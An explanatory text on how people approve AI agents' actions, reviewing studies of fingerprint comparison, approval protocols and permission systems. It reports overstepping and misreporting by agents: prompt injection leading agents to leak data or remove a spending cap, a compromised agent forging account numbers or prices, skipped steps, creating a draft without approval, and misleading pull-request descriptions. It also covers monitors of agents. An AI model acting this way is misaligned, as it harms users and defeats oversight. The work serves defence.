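When people compare full key fingerprints (digests of public keys), an attacker can generate keys until one has a fingerprint that looks like the right one. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016) tested how often people mistake such a fingerprint for the right one. They recruited 1,047 participants through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant saw a "security code" on a business card and another on a picture of a phone beside it, and said whether the codes matched. The researchers counted 40 comparisons per person, ten in each of four formats, including one near match per format.

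The codes represented 112 bits. In a near match, the attacker's code had the same first 24 and last 24 bits as the real one, and half of the 64 bits in between. The researchers calculated the chance of finding such a code, or a closer one, in 2^49 attempts:

```
1 − (1 − [C(64,1) + C(64,2) + … + C(64,32)] / 2^112)^(2^49)  ≈  0.66
```

The fraction is the chance that a random code matches the real one at both ends and differs from it in at most 32 of the middle bits. A search of this size takes a lot of computation but is possible, whereas searching for a code that matches all 112 bits is not.

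| Format | Near matches missed | Matching codes rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits and the letters A to F) | 10.4% | 0.5% | 11.2 s |
| Words from the PGP list | 8.8% | 0.5% | 13.0 s |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | 8.5% | 2.6% | 10.2 s |
| Digits only | 6.3% | 0.3% | 10.6 s |
| Words from a larger list | 5.7% | 0.4% | 8.7 s |
| Sentences | 3.0% | 1.5% | 12.3 s |

The sentences were grammatical but meaningless, such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer". People may notice a wrong word more easily than a wrong digit, but the test also favoured words somewhat, because the researchers told participants that attackers would not use misspellings.

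*Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) tested five text formats and three picture formats with 661 participants. Participants played an accountant updating employees' records and had to compare fingerprints for each of 30 employees, one of which was an attack, as Cranor, a co-author, describes in *Real humans, simulated attacks* (2017). Between 6% and 72% of attacks succeeded, depending on the format and how the screen presented it. People compared pictures faster than text, but the pictures varied widely in how well they exposed attacks, and participants missed the most attacks when the fingerprint was a drawing of a unicorn.

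The two studies got different results even for plain digits. Tan's participants missed 35% of attacks on 48-digit numbers, compared with 6% for Dechand's 34-digit numbers. Turner and colleagues suggest that Dechand's participants were unusually attentive. They had reason to be, since they knew they were checking for eavesdroppers and one pair in ten was false. Tan's accountants had other work to do and saw only one false pair in 30. The strings also differed in length, so it's hard to say how much each factor contributed. Tan's setup is closer to using an agent, where an approval request interrupts other work.

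To isolate the effect of length, Turner and colleagues gave 162 people on Mechanical Turk numbers of 20, 40 or 60 digits, printed in groups of five. Each person judged 20 pairs, of which 12 matched, four differed completely and four differed in one group just after the middle.

| Length | Near matches missed | People who missed all four | Matching pairs rejected | Hashes needed to find a near match |
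|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 6% | 0.9% | 2^16.6 |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | 22% | 2.7% | 2^49.8 |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 31% | 2.0% | 2^83.0 |

Signal and WhatsApp use 60 digits, so their users might miss almost half of such attacks. The last column shows why this doesn't make 20 digits safer. In a 60-digit number, half the digits come from each person's key, and the attacker replaces one key. To change only one group of digits, they must match the other five groups in that half. Matching those 25 digits takes about 10^25, or 2^83, attempts. The apps also hash each key 5,200 times, which raises the work to about 2^95 hashes. With 20 digits, an attacker needs only about 100,000 hashes to find a near match, or 2^29 with the repeated hashing. The study therefore tested longer strings against much stronger attackers. The altered group also fell at different places in the line, which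 may explain some of the difference.

### When false strings look nothing alike

An attacker can't prepare a near match in this way against Vaudenay's protocol, because the commitment forces them to choose before they know what the strings will be. If an agent tampers with the bank's message, the bank and the phone get unrelated strings. Two random six-digit numbers differ in exactly one digit with probability 6 · 9 / 10^6, or about one in 18,500, so the attack usually works only if the user accepts two numbers that look nothing alike.

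In Turner's study, the researchers used pairs of completely different strings to check whether participants were paying attention. They excluded anyone who got one wrong, which was 22 of the 184 people who finished, or 12%. The published error rates therefore leave out the people a short-string protocol would fail to protect. Dechand and colleagues likewise excluded 46 of their 1,047 participants for failing checks with obviously different codes.

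These were paid workers with nothing at risk, so the share might be lower among people protecting their own money. But someone who has seen hundreds of matching strings may stop comparing them.

The wording of the question may also matter. In a pilot with friends and family, Turner and colleagues asked "Are Alice and Bob's messages safe?", and 17 of 60 people accepted at least one pair of completely different numbers. Some said it took them a long time to realize they were supposed to compare numbers. The researchers changed the question to "Do the numbers match?" and added instructions. Fewer people failed in the main study, but its participants came from a different group, so the wording may not fully explain the difference. An approval screen that asks "Is this payment safe?" would risk the same confusion.

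### Copying a string instead of confirming a match

Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with four ways to use a short number on two devices:

| Method | What the user does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare | Says whether the numbers on the two devices match | The user can say yes without looking |
| Select | Picks the first device's number from a list on the second | Slow, with many errors |
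| Copy | Types the first device's number into the second | Slow, with many errors |
| Choose | Makes up a number and types it into both | People choose predictable numbers, and the number must stay secret |

Comparing strings was faster and produced fewer errors than copying or selecting them. But a copying mistake usually doesn't harm security, because the device rejects a mistyped string and prompts the user to try again, whereas it accepts the attacker's message if the user wrongly confirms a match. Vazquez Sandoval and colleagues favour having people enter a shared password for much the same reason, since anyone who makes a mistake only has to try again.

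Copying also means that a machine compares the strings, so a bored user can't overlook a mismatch. In the example, the user would type the bank's string into the phone, and the phone would compare it with its own. An inattentive user can't just tap "match", because they have to find the bank's string first. The phone must not display its own string on the same screen, or the user could copy that one.

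SafeSlinger, a messaging app that Dechand and colleagues describe, shows a three-word phrase with two decoys, so someone who taps at random has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. Selecting from a list like this takes less typing and seems to offer similar protection, but Tan and colleagues found that people made more mistakes when selecting a fingerprint than when confirming one. A list may encourage people to pick the closest option even if none matches. This would be less of a problem with short random strings, where a near match is unlikely.

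### Comparing only part of a string

People who do compare strings may stop after a few characters. Turner's participants took a median of 3.4 seconds to reject completely different 60-digit numbers but 10.7 seconds to accept identical ones, which suggests that they stopped at the first difference they saw. Stopping at a difference is sensible, but people who stop early without finding one may accept strings that differ later on.

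*The Security of Lazy Users in Out-of-Band Authentication* (Naor, Rotem and Segev, 2018) analyzes how much protection remains when users compare only part of a string. WhatsApp's 60-digit number can provide no protection in this case, because the first 30 digits depend on one person's key and the last 30 on the other's. If users compare only one half, an attacker who replaced the key behind the other half succeeds every time.

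Vaudenay's protocol copes much better. If the user checks r bits of the string, whichever they are, a false message passes with probability at most

```
2^−r + ν
```

where ν is a negligible term for attacks on the commitment. This works because the commitment ties the whole message to the whole random string. An attacker who changes any part of the message faces the same uncertainty about every bit. A user who checks 8 bits of a 20-bit string therefore still limits the agent to about one chance in 256. With a six-digit number, checking three digits leaves one chance in 1,000, and checking all six leaves one in a million.

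Hashing WhatsApp's 60 digits again, so that every digit depended on both keys, would not give the same protection. If people read only a short part, the attacker could run the same search that defeats a truncated hash, and a few hundred attempts would be enough to match 8 bits.

No protocol can do appreciably better than Vaudenay's for users who read the whole string, and Naor and colleagues also proved that this holds for users who read only part of it.

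The bound assumes that the user's choice of digits doesn't depend on which ones match. If an agent could draw the user's attention to any three matching digits in two six-digit numbers, for example by covering the others with a notification, it would succeed whenever at least three of the six matched by chance. That happens about 1.6% of the time, 16 times as often as a chance match on three digits the user picked beforehand. An agent shouldn't be able to do this on a trusted device, but it could if one of the strings appeared on the laptop.

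A user who checks no digits gets no protection. Security researcher Gutmann writes that many people never check the fingerprints SSH shows them when they connect to a remote computer. Turner and colleagues report that when Gutmann asked two large organizations with several thousand computer-literate users, staff couldn't recall anyone ever having verified one. Gutmann also describes an attack that relies on this habit. SSH gives a stern warning if a server's usual key changes, so the attacker makes the connection use a different version of the protocol, for which the victim's computer has no key on record. The victim sees only the milder message for a new server and accepts it.

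### Which protocols survive human error

Most proofs about these protocols assume that people follow every instruction. Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, replaced this assumption with three kinds of user:

- An infallible user follows every step.
- An untrained user may do anything, including whatever the attacker asks.
- A rule-based user is untrained but always keeps certain simple rules, such as typing a password only into the trusted device, or comparing any payment they read with the one they intended.

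The protocol verifier Tamarin has been used to check which guarantees hold for infallible and untrained users. One of the protocols checked, MP-Auth, shows a payment on the user's phone and waits for them to press OK. It is secure for an infallible user, but an untrained user may press OK without reading, so the agent can submit a €500 payment and have it approved.

Telling users to compare every payment they read does not fix this, because someone who presses OK without looking has not read a payment and so has not broken the rule. Basin and colleagues found that none of their four rules, alone or together, made this version secure.

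In the revised protocol, the phone shows a random code beside the payment, and the user must type that code into the phone. This forces the user to look at the screen. A user who also follows the rule about comparing payments notices the €500 and stops, but one who doesn't can still copy the code without reading the payment.

The researchers compared several other systems, adding payment details to those designed only for logging in. The table shows whether the service can be sure that the user sent the payment it receives, even if the agent controls the computer:

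| System | Infallible user | User who compares payments | Untrained user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-Auth with an OK button | Yes | No | No |
| MP-Auth with a code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cronto, with a code copied from the phone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google's two-step login or a one-time password by text, with the payment shown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phoolproof, with the payment typed into the phone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
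| Sound-Proof, which compares background noise around the phone and computer | No | No | No |

Cronto, Google's system and one-time passwords were secure for logging in even with an untrained user, because the login could not succeed unless the user took part. A system can therefore be much better at confirming who is present than at confirming what they agreed to.

Only Phoolproof protected payments for untrained users. The phone signs what the user types, so the agent cannot present its own payment for approval. The protocol guarantees that the user entered the payment, but not that they wanted to make it. If the agent falsely told the user that Alice had a new account number and the user typed it in, the guarantee would still hold.

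The model also treats the code and the payment as one message, so a user who follows the comparison rule either reads both or ignores both. A real person may sometimes read the code but skip the payment. The table shows which mistakes a design can tolerate, but experiments are needed to measure how often people make them.

### Reading requests

Dialog boxes resemble approval requests more than key fingerprints do. Cranor describes experiments in which 2,227 people on Mechanical Turk encountered dialogs about installing software, some of it suspicious. The researchers designed new dialogs to draw attention to the information people needed for the decision, and these reduced suspicious installations without preventing harmless ones. Making people swipe, type or wait worked particularly well, and a follow-up found that swiping and typing still worked after many exposures.

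These results suggest that an approval screen should ask for more than a tap when the stakes are high. Together with Basin's analysis, they also suggest having users type the amount, which would at least make them deal with a part of the request that could be wrong. Typing a random code shows only that they found the code. Typing the amount would be tedious for routine actions, though. In Dechand's study, 931 people started the task and gave up, nearly as many as finished, and 160 participants called it annoying. Someone who finds an agent's requests annoying can often switch to automatic approval.

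People can also read a request carefully and still misjudge it. In a laboratory study that Cranor describes, participants bought paper clips from Amazon and then received an email asking them to approve a delay in the order. The link led to a fake site at amazonaccounts.net. Most participants fell for it. One had looked at the address and thought it was genuine. Others closed the browser several times, but each time returned to the email and clicked the link again. The purchase was real, so participants had reason to expect a message about it. An agent already handling a payment to Alice can likewise ask for approval when the user expects to be asked.

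None of these experiments involved approving an AI agent's actions, so their error rates can't be applied directly to that task. Dechand and colleagues point out that people on Mechanical Turk tend to be better than average at tasks with text and images. They also found in a pilot that participants who saw frequent attacks became more alert and caught more of them. An agent's user may see hundreds of genuine requests before a false one, and so may well do worse than someone who sees one in ten or one in 30. But a payment has meaning, unlike a string of random digits, and a user who has just asked for €50 should find €500 easier to spot than a changed digit in a fingerprint.

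The payee is harder to check, because few people remember Alice's account number. Cryptocurrency addresses pose the same problem as key fingerprints. An Ethereum address is 40 hexadecimal digits taken from the hash of a public key, so an attacker can generate keys until the address starts and ends like Alice's. Matching the first four and last four digits takes about 16^8 (4.3 billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can easily make. A user who checks only the two ends would approve the wrong payee, even if the trusted device displays the full address correctly.

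## What an accurate approval screen cannot tell the approver

A person can tell whether two strings match from the strings alone, without knowing what they are for. Approving an action is harder, even when a trusted device shows the exact request and the user reads every word. The screen can show that the bank is about to send €500 to a particular account, but not whether the user owes that money or whether the account belongs to the person they owe, because that depends on facts outside the request.

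### When the request is nearly enough

For many everyday actions, those facts are few and the user already knows them. Someone who has just asked an agent to pay Alice €50 knows the payee and the amount. If the action is sending a text message, a screen that shows the recipient and the words lets the user read exactly what the recipient will read. A request to delete three named files is almost as complete. The tests by Irshad and colleagues support this view, since no attack succeeded once the browser read the recipient and amount from the form and checked them against the user's instruction. For actions like these, a trusted screen with a few fields may be all most people need.

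The method works because the instruction contains the right values. But "pay the plumber's invoice" contains neither an amount nor an account number, and "delete the duplicates" doesn't list any files. People give agents tasks like these because they don't want to look up the details.

### When the agent supplies the correct answer

Suppose a plumber emails an invoice for €180 and the user asks the agent to pay it. The agent replaces the plumber's account number with a stranger's in the invoice shown on the laptop, and sends the bank a request to pay the stranger. The phone shows this request accurately. The user compares the account numbers on the phone and the laptop digit by digit, sees that they match, and approves.

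The phone's display was accurate, but the user's reference value, the number they took to be correct, came from the agent. The agent controls one side of the comparison, as it does when the laptop displays a bank's string, so checking more carefully doesn't help. A fraudster without access to the laptop can also supply a false reference value by emailing a forged invoice.

Prices and recommendations are also reference values. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, the agent inflated a rival company's price so that the attacker's preferred transport looked like the better deal. An approval screen would accurately show the ticket the user chose, but not the real price of the one they rejected.

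Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer, 8.6% reported noticing something odd or being unsure. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task. Nobody in the study had a separate approval device, so these figures measure how often people doubted what an agent told them. The alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real version would need software to detect such output.

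For payments, the best protection is to save the payee's details before the agent can influence them. The user could copy the plumber's account number into the phone from a paper bill, and the phone could then label each request "saved payee" or "new account". A "new account" label on a payment to a plumber the user has paid for years is a strong warning. But the label will also appear if the plumber really has changed banks, and it is little help with a first payment. If the user instead saves the number from an invoice on the laptop and it belongs to a stranger, the phone will label every later payment to that stranger "saved payee".

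The user therefore needs another source to check a first payment. The user can phone the plumber, using a number that doesn't come from the invoice on the laptop. The bank can also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. This would catch a stranger's account labelled with the plumber's name, but not a false invoice from a company that owns the account.

Sambrook and Sovio run into the same limit with agents that sign software changes. Registering a hash in advance works for a change the owner has already reviewed. But if the owner asks the agent to find and fix a bug, the fix doesn't exist yet, so there is no hash to register and a person has to judge the result.

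### Harmless steps with a harmful result

An action can also match the user's instructions in every visible detail and still do something the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. The user has to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier to see the problem.

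The same paper tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Half of the requests they reviewed violated the user's restrictions. Some of these violations were visible, while others arose only in combination with earlier steps.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
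| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the exact details still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. The history helped but took time to read. The statement of the combined effect may have helped further, but with so few participants, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

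A trustworthy program has to produce that statement, because the agent could otherwise leave out the raw data. The researchers built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which sources. It caught 107 of 120 violations. When it could block actions without asking anyone, it reduced the runs in which unauthorized actions went through from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

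But the monitor needs a complete record. When parts were missing and it blocked everything it couldn't assess, agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. Gaps are likely in practice, since a bank, an email provider and a laptop each record only some of what an agent does.

Sequences of payments are easier to control because a bank can total the amounts. An agent that can't get a €500 payment approved might request €50 ten times. If the bank enforces a daily limit of €100, the user can lose no more than that in a day, whatever they approve. But each bank can count only its own payments, so an agent with access to accounts at three banks can spend up to the limit at each one.

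The agent must also be unable to raise the limit. Breckenridge and colleagues tested agents with access to the user's email and a cryptocurrency wallet that had a $10 spending cap. As in their Amazon test, malicious emails got some agents to use a code sent to the inbox, and seven of the ten models removed the cap at least once. Raising a limit should therefore require approval at least as strong as the approval for spending the money. A limit on totals would not have helped in the auditor example, because sending a single file does all the damage.

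An agent can also cause harm by skipping a step. Suppose the user asks it to copy their photos to an external drive and then delete them from the laptop. The agent skips the copying and asks to delete the photos. The phone accurately lists the photos to be deleted, and the user approves because they assume the copies exist. As in the rent payment example, approval-binding does not prevent this.

A single service can enforce the right order of steps, but this is harder across separate services, such as two competing insurers when a user switches between them. The user can still approve the steps in an order that is safe to interrupt, by approving the purchase of the new policy, waiting for the new insurer's confirmation to reach the phone directly, and only then approving the cancellation of the old policy.

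Approving a plan of the whole task might reveal a missing step sooner, such as copying photos before deleting them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes a system in which the agent writes a step-by-step plan that the user can edit. The user then approves or changes each action as the agent reaches it. But the agent could include the copying step in the plan and then skip it, so something outside its control would have to check that the copies exist. A plan also can't include details the agent has yet to find, such as the account number on an invoice it hasn't opened. Approving a plan is therefore more useful in addition to approving individual actions than as a replacement for it.

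### Effects that the request does not show

A request to run a script or install a program can be accurate and complete without revealing what will happen. Weng's tests showed that software often can't work this out either. Showing the user all the code only helps if they understand it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. They accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Labelling the author as a human or an AI made no clear difference.

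Developers say they are more careful than this. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence for changes written by AI. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block one written by a person. Just over half said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve AI-written code, but complex code makes this reasoning difficult.

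Permissions that stay in force create a similar problem, because their effects depend on what happens later. Sambrook and Sovio cite a flaw in a code editor that asked the user to approve a tool's configuration once and then trusted it by name, so an attacker could change the command inside the configuration after the approval. Tying the approval to a hash of the contents would prevent this. But a hash can't cover permission to read a folder, because the user may later add files that they don't want the agent to see.

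Current products don't always let people take such permissions back. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June. They found no way to revoke a folder permission within the app for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

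Michael and Roesner also found that the commercial agents tended either to ask the user constantly or to rely on automated reviewers that the user could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot sometimes relied on automated review even when the user had chosen "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft without asking, and when questioned it said that it had inferred permission from the request.

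If permissions have firm limits, the user needs to know only the most a script could do, not what it will do. A script that can access one folder and has no network connection may ruin the files in that folder, but it can't send them to anyone. The system can enforce these limits without understanding the script, and the approval screen can display them accurately. But it is hard to choose the limits beforehand. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines, which would hinder someone booking through a specialist travel agency.

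People may also avoid making the choice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

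| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. It isn't clear why they were more lenient than the people who had set no rules.

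Some unrequested actions were harmless. Most participants were happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and nobody was spending their own money. The rules also covered very broad categories, and the study didn't test narrower permissions, such as payments of up to €100 a week to three saved payees, which would leave less to decide later.

### The agent's timing and arguments

Suppose the phone correctly shows a €500 payment to an unfamiliar account, and the user hesitates. On the laptop, the agent explains that Alice now wants the deposit as well, that she is using her sister's account, and that the booking will lapse in ten minutes. The agent has also waited to ask until the user is boarding a train. Kodathala and colleagues' results support keeping the agent's explanation off the approval card, but the user can still read it in the chat, and it fits every detail on the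 phone.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for a particular answer. When people learned after each conversation whether they had been right, they came to trust advisers that were always right (67%) more than those that were always wrong (21%). Without this feedback, advisers that were always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and advisers that were always right persuaded them no more often.

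People who approve an agent's actions often get feedback late or not at all. Alice will probably ask about a missing €50, but the user may never learn that the auditor received the raw data. Feedback can also help an attacker. Jones and colleagues found that people trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% compared with 65%), and that a good record helped the AI advisers more. If an agent has handled payments properly for months, its user will still trust it after someone plants an instruction in an email it reads.

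The questions in these experiments were hard: people in an earlier trial got only 47% right when choosing between two options. A user who remembers asking for €50 should be harder to persuade. True claims were more convincing than false ones only when people had been very confident of their answer beforehand. An agent's arguments are therefore likely to matter most when the user has no value of their own to check against.

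Arguments don't need to be forceful to influence people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgements, such as whether a student had passed a course, using an AI prediction. People followed the prediction more often when a neutral explanation accompanied it, but their judgements were no more accurate, partly because they also followed more of the wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive wording had less effect than neutral wording. All the explanations were honest attempts to support the AI's prediction, so the experiment doesn't show what deliberate deception would achieve.

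Software reviewers seem harder to mislead, perhaps because they can examine the change itself. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) covers 23,247 code changes submitted by agents. In 1.7% of them, the agent's description badly misrepresented the code, most often by claiming changes it had not made. Projects accepted 28.3% of these submissions, compared with 80.0% of those with more accurate descriptions. The misdescribed code may also have been worse in other ways, so reviewers didn't necessarily notice the false descriptions.

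Delay can weaken the agent's control over timing. If the bank holds every large payment to a new account overnight and lets the user cancel from the phone, a ten-minute deadline no longer forces a rushed decision. The delay helps mainly by giving the user time to learn something new, for example by texting Alice. Rereading the agent's explanation overnight would help very little. In the closest test, Li and colleagues' interrupting alert combined a pause with a warning, but three-quarters of people still suspected nothing. Users could also review non-urgent requests together, at a time they choose, which would make ten payments of €50 easier to spot.

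A second reviewer helps only if they can stop the action or know something the user doesn't. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46.1% of them. Their prompts contained the same description that other participants saw, so the model's review gave them no new information. Bybit's three signers had the same problem, since they all relied on one website. In a company, a colleague who checks an invoice against the original order, without reading the agent's explanation, is more likely to catch a false invoice. For the payment in the example, the best second reviewer is Alice, who knows how much the user owes her and which account is hers.
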